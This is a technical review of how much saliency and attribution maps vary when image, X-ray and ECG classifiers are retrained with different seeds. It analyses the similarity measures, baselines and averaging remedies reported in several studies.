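The pictures in the article make the variation look larger than it typically is. The researchers hand-picked the networks for the input-gradient examples to show variability, and for the comparison of methods they also searched for images with particularly large differences. In one example, the areas that two networks highlighted on a golf ball barely overlap. The researchers call these pictures counter-examples, and one is enough to show that a single map can mislead. The ratios show how much maps differ on average.

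### How stable is Grad-CAM?

Grad-CAM's high ratios need a different baseline. The value of 0.18 for pure noise assumes scores centred on zero, but standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the scores of different maps cannot cancel out. If every pixel in every map were an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each pixel would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, giving a ratio of 1.73. Two such maps would have an expected cosine similarity of 0.75 even though they were unrelated. Only two of the six top-layer Grad-CAM ratios are higher than 1.73, both for ResNets on Imagenette.

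The baseline also depends on the shape of the noise. For random values from a bell curve centred on zero, with negative values set to zero, the ratio would be 0.68. For heatmaps in which each cell has an 85 per cent chance of being fully lit, it would be 2.4, about the same as for ResNet18 on Imagenette. Heatmaps that cover most of the image can therefore score well even if they don't consistently highlight the same specific areas. The main text of the article does not state whether the Grad-CAM maps kept their negative values or whether the researchers rescaled each map, so it is unclear which baseline applies.

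Woerl and colleagues also computed SSIM, which is harder to inflate in this way because it compares how two maps vary around their local averages. The methods ranked similarly, except that LIME did somewhat worse. This supports Grad-CAM's lead, but the comparison covers only four images. SSIM is also biased towards smooth heatmaps, because any window where both maps are flat and equally bright scores close to 1.

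A second study shows how much the choice of measure matters. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their saliency maps for 512 test images. The networks differed in training data as well as seed, so networks trained on the same data might agree more. The overlap in the table below is the Jaccard overlap.

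| Attribution method | SSIM | Overlap of the top 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 |

The two Grad-CAM maps look almost identical by SSIM, but their most important pixels rarely coincide. The images have 50,176 pixels, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.005, and all three methods are well above that. However, a ResNet50 heatmap at this resolution has only 7 by 7 cells of 1,024 pixels each, so the top 500 pixels would normally surround a single peak. An overlap of 0.11 suggests that the two heatmaps usually peaked in different places, even if they covered much of the same region.

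Part of the high SSIM may come from the photographs. Ye and Farnia produced their Grad-CAM maps as colour images with the heatmap laid over the photograph, and their SSIM settings include one for colour images. If they compared these overlays, the shared photograph would raise SSIM whatever the heatmaps looked like, and would also make the overlap figure harder to interpret.

### Where the variation comes from

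Woerl and colleagues tested whether the divergence came from their fast training schedule, which raises the learning rate and then lowers it. They trained another 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette with ordinary stochastic gradient descent for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, halving the learning rate after epochs 15 and 25. These networks were slightly less accurate. Their ratio of signal to noise was 0.79, somewhat higher than with the fast schedule, but the noise was still larger than the signal. Replacing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics from each batch, with a version that treats each image separately barely changed the ratio, from 0.694 to 0.702.

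To separate the effect of the starting weights from that of randomness during training, they trained an ensemble of ResNet18 networks that all started from the same weights. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, and cosine similarity from 0.33 to 0.41, but the maps still highlighted different places.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the starting weights contribute. The variance of the maps splits into a part B that comes from differences between starting points and a remainder that comes from training. With the starting weights fixed, B no longer counts as noise. The 30 maps share whatever that starting point contributes, so B counts as signal instead:

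$$0.830^2 = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + B}{\lVert\sigma\rVert^2 - B}, \qquad \lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 0.694^2\,\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$$

Solving for B gives 0.12‖σ‖², so the starting weights account for about 12 per cent of the variance. The rest comes from batch order and anything else that varies during training.

This estimate is uncertain because the baseline ratio in these comparisons is 0.694, but the ratio for ResNet18 on Imagenette is 0.589 in the main results. The article does not explain this gap of 0.105, which is nearly as large as the 0.136 gained by fixing the starting weights.

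Wang and colleagues found that sharing starting weights had an even smaller effect in a comparison of far more pairs of networks. Networks with different starting weights had a mean cosine similarity of 0.075, while two groups that each shared one set of starting weights reached 0.088 and 0.086. Using the same batch order with different starting weights made no real difference (0.076).

Data order therefore matters in deep networks, unlike in the linear two-pixel model. Two networks that start from identical weights soon diverge if they are trained on the same images in a different order, and by the end of training their saliency maps differ almost as much as if they had started from different weights.

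Woerl and colleagues used FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, to study the effect of network design. They started with a single convolutional layer followed by a linear classifier, then varied the number of filters from 4 to 128 and the number of convolutional layers from one to four. They also switched the nonlinear operations ReLU and max-pooling on and off, and trained 20 networks for each combination. With 20 networks, pure noise gives a ratio of 0.22.

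Wider networks had more stable maps, and the ratio grew roughly with the square root of the width. The researchers attribute this to averaging, since wider networks combine more parallel paths from the image to the output. Deeper networks had less stable maps. Adding a nonlinear operation, whether ReLU or max-pooling, caused the largest drop. Simple linear models whose training problem is convex had by far the highest ratios. Convexity means that gradient descent cannot get stuck in different local minima. Nonlinearity may make training settle in different minima or amplify small numerical differences, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

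The most stable models are therefore also the most limited. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so its map never changes between images and cannot be used to explain why a particular shirt looks like a shirt.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect of width on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They also found that a narrow network resembles a wide one more than another narrow one. This makes sense if narrow and wide networks share an average gradient direction and the wide ones scatter less around it. For example, if wide networks have a mean similarity of 0.16 to each other and narrow ones 0.04, a shared average direction would give a similarity of √(0.16 × 0.04) = 0.08 between a wide network and a narrow one.

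### Averaging the maps

Woerl and colleagues propose training many networks and averaging their maps. If the noise at each pixel has variance σ² and is independent across n maps, averaging reduces the variance to σ²/n and the standard deviation to σ/√n. The signal is the same in every network, so averaging preserves it and multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √n, about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7.1 for 50.

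Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises an input-gradient ratio of 0.59 to about 3.2. If two teams each trained 30 networks, their average maps would have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.26 for two single networks. Halving the remaining noise takes four times as many networks. Woerl and colleagues write that averaging 30 networks lifts all their ratios well above 1. For the weakest SHAP result, this depends on the correction for residual noise, since the averaged ratio is 1.4 without it and 0.95 with it.

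Direct measurements support the idea. Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient directions of 100 networks and found that the averages were nearly identical across different widths and depths of the same type of architecture.

Averaging removes only what varies from seed to seed. Wang and colleagues describe the average direction as a property of the architecture, so averaging 30 convolutional networks may give a different map from averaging 30 residual networks. The average map may also depend on training settings that all the networks share. If all the networks rely on the same misleading cue in the data, the average map will highlight it more clearly than any single map does. Averaging also doesn't correct flaws in the attribution method. For example, a feature that has saturated the output of all 30 networks still has a gradient of zero in the average map.

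An average map may also fail to match any of the networks. If half of the networks recognise cars by their headlights and the other half by their wheels, the average highlights both, although no network uses both. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which parts of a car are informative, but it misleads an auditor who has to explain a decision by a company's deployed network, because that network may ignore the wheels.

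Woerl and colleagues generated images that maximise a class's logit, once for a single ResNet18 and once for an ensemble of 20. The ensemble's images often looked cleaner and showed more complete versions of the class's typical features. This is a judgement by eye, but it fits the theory that each network learns only some of the redundant evidence and an ensemble covers more of it.

Ye and Farnia propose SmoothGrad as an alternative that needs only one network. Averaging the maps from 100 noisy copies of an image raised the overlap of the top 500 pixels between their two ResNet50 networks from 0.061 to 0.122 for input gradients, and from 0.085 to 0.163 for Integrated Gradients. They also prove upper bounds on how much a map can change when one training image changes, which shrink as the noise increases.

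Smoothing, however, makes a map less faithful to the network's own gradient, and the bound on this error grows in proportion to the amount of noise. With very heavy noise, the map would be almost perfectly stable but would hardly depend on the network. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend less smoothing for finding the cause of a network's mistake and more for studying the phenomenon behind the data.

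The 30-network results are less encouraging. On Imagenette, SmoothGrad applied on top of Integrated Gradients had no better a ratio than Integrated Gradients alone for any architecture, and for ResNet101 its ratio was clearly lower, at 0.47 compared with 0.58. On CIFAR10, smoothing helped, most of all for ResNet101, where the ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Because the two methods were tested on different subsets of images, small differences between them mean little. Smoothing may remove fine-grained noise, which strongly affects pixel-by-pixel comparisons, without changing which object part the network relies on.

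### Vision transformers

Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches through attention, and the network's final layer, the classification head, usually predicts the label from that token alone.

Input gradients appear to vary even more between vision transformers than between convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues trained 100 transformers at each of four widths on CIFAR10 and found their gradients much more dispersed, although the gradients of wider transformers again agreed more.

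*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studies a different kind of map, produced by patch decoding, which applies the classification head to each patch token as if it were the class token. For a photograph of an elephant, the patches' "elephant" scores form the map. The method is popular because it needs no gradients. Unlike input gradients, it uses a hidden layer's output, so two functionally equivalent networks are not guaranteed to get the same map.

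Schaffer and colleagues sorted the networks by comparing the average score of patches on the object with that of background patches. They call a network aligned if the object scores higher in at least two thirds of the images, inverted if it scores higher in less than one third, and unexplainable otherwise. Of 25 publicly available classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. DeiT-S/16, one of the inverted networks, gave the object the higher score in only 1.4 per cent of images but labelled 90.6 per cent of the images correctly. Models trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, were all inverted. But these networks differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed.

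For a controlled test, the researchers trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images of 20 by 20 pixels. Each image contained an 8 by 8 object at a random position, surrounded by random noise. Some of the networks were classifiers, trained to identify which of 10 or 20 classes the object belonged to. The others were contrastive models, trained to match each image with a paired vector, much as CLIP matches images with captions.

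The variable with the strongest effect was the object-to-background-noise ratio, which compares the spread of the object's pixel values with that of the background:

$$\text{OBNR} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of an object pixel}}{\text{average variance of a background pixel}}}$$

The object is hardest to tell apart from its surroundings when the ratio is 1. Classifiers tended to be aligned at low ratios, unexplainable near 1 and inverted at high ratios. Contrastive models tended to be aligned near 1 and inverted at both extremes. Schaffer and colleagues tested 66 classifier settings and 81 contrastive settings, each with three seeds, and discarded 11 contrastive runs that failed to converge.

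In some settings the seed changed the type of map. In one contrastive setting, the three seeds gave an aligned network, an inverted network and an unexplainable network. In another, where contrastive models were usually aligned, one seed gave an inverted network. Among the classifiers, one of three seeds gave a partly inverted network in a setting that favoured alignment, and in another setting some seeds led to different patterns for different classes. Networks trained on the same task reached similar performance, so the odd maps did not come from failed training.

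Lack of data does not explain the differences either. The researchers generated new images at every training step, more than 61 million for each classifier, and the networks within a setting all learned from the same distribution.

It is less clear how often seeds disagree. Schaffer and colleagues describe such disagreements as occasional and show eight settings as examples, six contrastive and two for classifiers, but they do not report how many of the 147 settings had seeds with different types of map. Their plots of all the runs do not show this either, because each plot combines different seeds with different task settings. Three seeds per setting are also too few to measure a rare outcome. If one run in ten departed from the usual type, about 73 per cent of settings would include no such run and would look completely stable.

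The researchers also proved that patch decoding can give opposite maps for networks with identical outputs. Their example is a transformer with one attention layer that classifies one-dimensional images. Each patch holds a certain amount of evidence for a class, and the class token adds up the evidence from all patches. The attention layer multiplies this total by a number α and the head divides by α again, so α has no effect on the network's output. But a patch token also carries its own evidence, which does not pass through the attention layer, and the head divides that by α too. Leaving out a constant, the decoded score of a patch is

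$$\log\left(\text{total evidence} + \frac{\text{evidence in this patch}}{\alpha}\right)$$

If three patches have evidence 8, 1 and 1, the total is 10 and the network's output for the class is log 10, or 2.30.

| | Score of the object patch | Score of each background patch | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | log 18 = 2.89 | log 11 = 2.40 | 2.30 |
| α = −1 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 9 = 2.20 | 2.30 |

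With α = 1 the object stands out, and with α = −1 it has the lowest score in the image. The loss depends only on the output, which is the same for both versions, so training does not favor either one. For very large positive or negative α, all patches have nearly the same score and the map is blank. The proof applies to a very simple network and cannot be used to predict which version a real network will learn.

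These two networks have identical input gradients because they compute the same function, so the difference between their maps comes entirely from the attribution method. The three contrastive models with three types of map may be a similar case, or they may rely on the image in different ways. Comparing their input gradients would help distinguish these possibilities, but Schaffer and colleagues leave gradient-based maps to future work.

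## Chest X-ray classifiers that can be told apart by their maps

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) cites a pneumonia classifier that had learned to detect a metal token in X-rays. The token identified the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, so the classifier still performed reasonably well. A saliency map can expose a cue like this, but it is of limited use if retraining gives a different map.

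Watson and colleagues retrained classifiers and found that a simple program could usually identify which of two networks a map came from. Their paper won the best paper award at WACV 2022, a computer vision conference (Computer Vision News, 2022).

### The networks and their training

Watson and colleagues took their chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a collection of 377,110 images with up to 14 disease labels each. They used only the 77,483 images with a label for edema, a build-up of fluid, so that each network had a single yes-or-no task. Of these, 47.2 per cent were positive. A program assigned the labels by reading radiologists' reports.

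For the X-ray classifier, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network. They also built ensembles of three of these networks, each trained on a subset of the data. For tests that needed less compute, they used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and a wider range of models: a plain network with two hidden layers, two small convolutional networks, GaborNet (whose first layer can only learn striped filters like those in models of human vision), ResNet18, two kinds of ensemble, and a support vector machine, which is not a neural network.

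They changed the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, and kept the training and test images the same. Changing the dropout rate is a larger intervention than changing the seed, because it alters a training setting as well as the random choices. They did not vary the dropout rate for the X-ray networks, and for SHAP maps of X-rays they reported only the effect of the seed.

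The single DenseNets had a mean accuracy of 75.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Two networks with this accuracy could disagree on almost half of the images. The paper does not mention limiting the comparison to images for which the networks predicted the same label, so some of the differences between maps may come from different predictions.

### How the consistency measure works

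Watson and colleagues considered cosine similarity and mean squared error too insensitive to small differences, so they trained a logistic regression for each pair of networks. They computed a map of every test image from both networks, labelled each map with the network it came from, and trained the regression to predict the label. Logistic regression multiplies each pixel's score by a weight, adds up the results and chooses one network if the total is above a threshold.

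If the classifier's accuracy M is 0.5, it does no better than a coin toss. Separability rescales the accuracy to run from 0 to 1, and consistency is one minus the average separability over all α pairs of networks:

$$S_{ab} = 2\,|M_{ab} - 0.5|, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} S_{ab}$$

For example, the researchers trained four convolutional networks on MNIST with different seeds. For one pair, the logistic regression identified the right network for 97.5 per cent of the SHAP maps. The separability is therefore 2 × (0.975 − 0.5) = 0.95, and the consistency is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Accuracy across the six pairs ranged from 97.3 to 97.9 per cent, giving an overall consistency of 0.049.

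The paper calls M the "training accuracy" from ten-fold cross-validation, which normally tests a classifier on data it was not trained on. If M was instead measured on the training data, a high value would be weak evidence that the two sets of maps differ, because a logistic regression with more pixels than maps can usually separate its own training data perfectly, even if both sets have the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), who analyse this general approach to comparing two sets of data in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use only accuracy on held-out examples.

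### Results

When every accuracy is at least 0.5, the average accuracy of the logistic regression is 1 minus half the consistency. The table includes the average accuracy because it is easier to interpret.

| Model | Data | Attribution method | Consistency | Average accuracy in identifying the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 83% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 | 83% |
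| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 92% |
| Plain network | MNIST | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
| Convolutional network, two layers | MNIST | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
| Convolutional network, one layer | MNIST | SHAP | 0.03 | 99% |
| GaborNet | MNIST | SHAP | 0 | 100% |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | SHAP | 0 | 100% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 0.22 | 89% |
| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 0.94 | 53% |

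For ResNet18, a single map was always enough to identify the network, even though all the copies labelled about 99 per cent of the digits correctly. Changing the seed, the data order or the dropout rate usually gave similar results for the same architecture.

The abstract gives an average consistency of about 33 per cent for deep networks, which matches the DenseNet results, but the eight SHAP results for neural networks and their ensembles average 13 per cent. The abstract contrasts the 33 per cent with 94 per cent for support vector machines, which the researchers tested only on MNIST. The X-ray results rest on few networks, since the SHAP figure for DenseNet-121 comes from six comparisons, the number of pairs among four networks.

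DenseNet's higher consistency may come from fine-tuning or from the task. X-ray maps could vary more from patient to patient than digit maps do from digit to digit, which would make the networks harder to identify even if they differed as much as the digit networks do.

In three randomly chosen X-rays, Watson and colleagues also found that the SHAP scores of two DenseNets differed in the lungs and heart and in the background. They suggest that the networks had learned different medically relevant features and different spurious ones. The experiment did not test whether any of the regions where the scores differed affected the predictions.

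### Differences between layers

Watson and colleagues also compared what each layer of the MNIST networks had learned, using a method called SVCCA. It represents each unit by its activations over many inputs, finds the main patterns of activity in a layer, and measures how strongly these correlate with the patterns in another network's layer. The order of the units does not matter, so two networks that stored the same features in different units would count as similar.

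The final layers of the two networks were very similar, but the convolutional layers were not. The researchers conclude that the networks are equally accurate because their final layers are similar, and that their maps differ because their convolutional layers differ. The similar final layers are unsurprising, since both networks have learned to output the correct digit. The differences in the convolutional layers are some evidence for the researchers' explanation of the maps, but such differences do not necessarily change a saliency map.

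They also compared consistency with two measures of map quality. Infidelity measures how poorly the map predicts the change in output when the input changes. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Consistency had a correlation of 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with sensitivity. Models with more consistent maps therefore tended to have slightly less faithful ones.

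Both correlations are weak, and the study has too few models to estimate them precisely. If each of the nine models with SHAP results is one data point, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.67 in size to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Watson and colleagues infer from these results that the inconsistency comes from the networks and not the attribution methods, but weak correlations cannot establish that.

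### Small differences can give a consistency of zero

Suppose two networks give identical maps except at one corner pixel, which the first network always scores 0 and the second always scores 0.001. A logistic regression can identify the network perfectly from this pixel, so the separability is 1 and the consistency is 0. But the maps would look the same to a doctor, and their cosine similarity would be almost 1. Low consistency shows that two networks' maps differ systematically, but not that the difference is large or affects how anyone would read the maps.

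Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into this problem when they used a classifier to tell real photographs from images made by a generative network. It separated them almost perfectly, however realistic the generated images looked, because those images all contained faint checkerboard patterns. They solved this by passing all the images through a network trained on natural photographs and comparing the resulting features instead of the pixels. A similar fix for saliency maps would be to add up the scores within each region of the lung before training the logistic regression. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also point out that a classifier's weights show which features it used to tell the two sets apart, so the weights for the X-ray maps could show whether the differences lay in the lungs or in the corners of the image.

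The results for the four MNIST networks suggest that the measure loses information when accuracy is close to 1. Watson and colleagues also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each pair, which ranges from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for ones that do not overlap. The divergence was 0.73 for the closest pair and 0.81 for another, but the logistic regression's accuracy was 0.975 for both.

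In a linear model, changing SHAP's background sample shifts a given pixel's score by the same amount in every map, because the sample affects only the average that SHAP subtracts. A logistic regression might therefore be able to distinguish two SHAP runs on the same network if each run draws a different background sample, as Hwang and colleagues describe.

Watson and colleagues' comparisons of networks with themselves do not rule this out. Each gave an accuracy of exactly 0.5 and a divergence of exactly 0, which indicates that the two sets of maps were identical. If so, the classifier had to score 0.5, because every map appears once under each label and the classifier can be right about only one of the two copies. Running SHAP twice on the same network with different background samples would be a more informative control.

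### Large differences can give a consistency of one

The measure can also miss large differences, because it compares the two networks' collections of maps, not their maps of each image. Suppose network A highlights the left lung in half of the patients and the right lung in the other half, and network B highlights the opposite lung in each patient. The two maps differ completely for every patient, but the two collections are the same, so the logistic regression can't do better than chance and the consistency is 1.

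This happens whenever the two networks have the same average map. With equal numbers of maps from each network, the best logistic regression then gives every pixel a weight of zero. The measure therefore mainly tests whether the average maps differ, and a high score does not mean that retraining would leave an individual patient's map unchanged.

Random noise in the attribution method also raises consistency, because it makes the networks harder to tell apart. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would score close to 1. This may partly explain why SHAP was more consistent than Integrated Gradients for the X-ray networks. In a poster on the study, Watson and colleagues attribute Integrated Gradients' lower score to its use of the network's weights. However, Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance, so it gives the same map for two networks that compute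 the same function, even if their weights differ. It also has no sampling noise that could hide differences between networks.

### Why support vector machines have stable maps

A support vector machine finds a boundary between two classes that leaves as wide a margin as possible. The one in this study had a radial basis function kernel, which means that it compares a new image with training images and gives more influence to similar ones. It can therefore learn curved boundaries. Training minimises

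$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i\,(w\cdot\phi(x_i) + b)\big)$$

where φ(x) is a fixed transformation of the image, y is +1 or −1 depending on its class, w and b are the learned parameters, and λ controls the strength of the penalty on large weights. The first term is a bowl-shaped function of w, and each term in the sum is also convex. The whole expression is therefore convex and has no separate local minima. Changing the order of the training images only changes the order of the sum.

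Burges and Crisp (1999), in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, work out when the SVM training problem has exactly one solution. If it has more than one, all the support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary, must have the maximum influence the penalty allows. A support vector machine trained twice on the same data should therefore give almost the same function and the same SHAP map, whatever the seed. Burges and Crisp note that neural networks, by contrast, can have local minima.

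Watson and colleagues suggest that neural networks are inconsistent because their training is random. But randomness alone would not cause this. A support vector machine trained with random steps would still reach the same solution if training ran long enough, because its training problem is convex and has only one solution.

The support vector machine's training may not have used the seed. In the popular scikit-learn library, the seed has no effect unless the user requests probability estimates, according to documentation reproduced by OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning data and experiments. The researchers do not name the library they used.

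It is therefore surprising that the accuracy of the support vector machines varied at all. The standard deviation was 0.4 points between seeds and 0.8 points between data orders, larger than for some of the neural networks. An optimiser that stopped early or a random subset of training images could explain this, but the paper mentions neither.

A consistency of 0.94 may be as good as a perfect score. The formula uses the absolute difference between the accuracy and 0.5, so random error in either direction lowers the consistency. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the two sets of maps have the same distribution, the accuracy on n held-out maps has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 200 maps, the expected consistency would then be 0.94, the same as the support vector machine's score. With 10,000 maps, it would be 0.99, so a score of 0.94 would suggest a small but real difference between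 the two sets.

The result shows that a nonlinear model can have stable maps, but the support vector machines were less accurate than ResNet18, at 94.1 per cent compared with 99.4 per cent.

### Why ensembles gain little on this measure

Averaging ten input-gradient maps would raise the expected cosine similarity from 0.26 to 0.78 for the ResNet18 networks in the study of 30 image classifiers. But the ensemble of three DenseNets had a consistency of 0.34, compared with 0.33 for a single DenseNet, even though the ensemble was about five points more accurate.

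Part of the explanation is that the logistic regression's accuracy depends on two quantities. One is the gap g between the average maps of two networks in the direction that best separates them, and the other is the spread s of individual maps in that direction. If the spread is the same for both networks and follows a bell curve, the accuracy is

$$M = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If g is 20 times s, M is essentially 1. Averaging ten networks shrinks the gap by a factor of about 3.2, but M is still 0.999 if the spread does not change. The average maps are much closer together, but the consistency stays at almost 0.

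This cannot explain the DenseNet result, because an accuracy of 83 per cent leaves plenty of room for improvement. If the gap shrank by a factor of √3 and the spread stayed the same, the consistency of the ensemble would be about 0.58. It was 0.34, so the spread probably shrank too. That would happen if much of the variation from one X-ray to the next was specific to each network, because averaging would reduce that variation as well as the gap. Training each member on only a subset of the data may also have made its maps less stable.

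Ensembles do not always fail on this measure. The ensemble of ten ResNets reached 0.22, compared with 0 for single ResNet18 networks. However, an ensemble of three networks with varied training settings scored 0 with Integrated Gradients.

### Later uses of the measure

Watson, Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, used the measure to train networks with more consistent maps. Their "explanation ensemble" has ten members and an extra network, the discriminator, which looks at a SHAP map and guesses which member produced it. The members learn to predict the correct label and also to make the discriminator guess wrongly:

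$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \Big[\text{CE}\big(m_i(x), y\big) - \beta\,\text{CE}\big(D(E_i(x)), i\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. The first term is member m_i's error in predicting the label y. The second is the discriminator D's error in identifying the member from its map E_i(x), weighted by β.

The researchers tested the method on six tasks with medical and genetic data. They left out images because the same pixel may not show the same thing in two images, while a column in a table always has the same meaning. The original measure has the same limitation, although MNIST digits and chest X-rays are fairly well aligned.

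The ensembles were more consistent than single networks on every task, but the size of the improvement depended on the measure. Watson and colleagues also calculated a version of consistency from the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

| Task | Consistency from separability, single network → ensemble | Consistency from divergence, single network → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
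| Diabetes, yes or no | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Diabetes, blood sugar level | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.66 |
| DNA type | 0.34 → 0.56 | 0.28 → 0.34 |
| Kingdom of organism | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.39 |
| Death in hospital | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.18 |

The breast cancer result improved by 262 per cent on the logistic regression measure and 11 per cent on the divergence measure. One reason for the difference may be that the discriminator does nearly the same job as the logistic regression, so the networks are trained to do well on that test. The blood sugar result does not fit this explanation, because it improved much more on the divergence measure.

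The improvements sometimes came with lower accuracy. On the yes-or-no diabetes task, which had the highest consistency, accuracy fell from 83.1 to 72.3 per cent. The researchers also note that a network can fool the discriminator by giving every feature the same importance, but it would then have to predict the same class for every patient.

Individual members of the ensembles were not reliably more consistent than ordinary networks. For the same diabetes task, a randomly chosen member had a consistency of 0.26, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary network, possibly because the members learned to agree with each other but not with members of separately trained ensembles. Watson and colleagues attribute much of the ensembles' improvement to averaging.

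Other researchers have used the finding but not the measure. Thackshanaramana cites the 2021 study as evidence that SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations change when networks are retrained with different seeds, but proposes a score for each input that measures how consistently models predicting the same label explain it. This score could detect the disagreement over left and right lungs that separability misses. For clinical use, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends training several versions of a network with different seeds and subsamples of the data to assess how sensitive its explanations are.

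## Repeatability of maps for radiographs, eye photographs and ECGs

Medical researchers have also retrained classifiers and measured how similar two maps of the same patient are. This tests repeatability more directly than separability, which is calculated from whole collections of maps and can miss disagreement about individual patients. The scores range from below 0.2 to above 0.8, partly because the studies used different measures and compared different things, from single pixels to averages over many brain scans.

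### Two networks for each lung disease

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight attribution methods on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned InceptionV3, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs, to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in a set of 10,675 X-rays and pneumonia in a set of 14,863. For each disease, they trained a second copy from a different random initialization, then used SSIM to compare the two networks' maps of the same test images.

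The copies performed about equally well. Their AUCs were 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax, and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia. AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

SmoothGrad maps were the least repeatable, with an SSIM of 0.176 for pneumothorax and 0.270 for pneumonia. XRAI maps were the most repeatable, at 0.643 and 0.836. XRAI starts from Integrated Gradients, divides the image into segments and adds the segments with the highest attribution first, so its maps consist of solid patches instead of scattered pixels.

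For comparison, Arun and colleagues trained pairs of networks to locate the disease. Two U-Nets, which mark the pixels that show a pneumothorax, had an SSIM of 0.976. Two RetinaNets, which draw boxes around signs of pneumonia, had an SSIM of 0.802, and XRAI was the only saliency method that scored higher. These networks have an advantage over classifiers because they are trained on human annotations of where the disease is. A classifier is trained only on whether the disease is present, so it can use any part of the image that predicts the answer. The U-Nets' score may also be high because a pneumothorax usually fills a small part of the X-ray. Both U-Nets should therefore leave most of the image close to zero, and matching blank areas raise SSIM.

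Arun and colleagues counted a method as repeatable if its SSIM was above 0.5, because they took SSIM to run from 0 to 1 and 0.5 is the midpoint. This threshold is a convention, and unrelated maps can easily exceed it. The researchers also measured two better baselines, the SSIM between one network's maps of different X-rays and the SSIM between a trained network's maps and those of a copy with randomised weights.

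| Method and disease | Two trained networks, same X-ray | One trained network, different X-rays | Trained and randomised network, same X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.314 | 0.565 |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.631 | 0.814 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.315 | 0.253 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.646 | 0.723 |

For pneumonia, the similarity between XRAI's two maps of a patient was clearly higher than either baseline. For pneumothorax, XRAI passed the 0.5 test, but its score was almost the same as the score for maps of two different patients. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a gradient map without negative gradients, passed for both diseases, but its maps of different patients also scored above 0.5, with SSIMs of 0.627 and 0.564.

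SmoothGrad maps of the same patient from two networks were less alike than maps of two different patients from one network. This may be because a network leaves the same texture or background pattern in all its maps, which raises the similarity measured in the different-patient baseline. The separability results for chest X-rays suggest that such patterns exist. A fairer baseline would compare one network's map of a patient with the other network's map of a different patient.

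These repeatability scores all come from a single pair of networks per disease. The standard deviations that Arun and colleagues report, such as 0.092 for XRAI on pneumothorax, measure variation between X-rays, so they do not show how much the scores would change with another pair. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two networks need not have the same explanation, but they consider some robustness to retraining desirable.

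### Ninety networks for nine heart diagnoses

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, compared far more networks. They used 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a hospital in Utrecht. Each ECG showed one representative heartbeat from eight leads, which are different electrical views of the heart. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten convolutional networks from different random starting weights, 90 in total. The mean AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

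They computed maps with 12 attribution methods and measured self-consistency. This is the average Pearson correlation between the maps of networks that differed only in their seed. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean from each map and compares the remaining scores point by point, so it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Ten networks give 45 pairs for each diagnosis.

| Maps included in the average | Mean correlation between seeds | Standard deviation |
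|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, the most consistent method | 0.82 | 0.12 |
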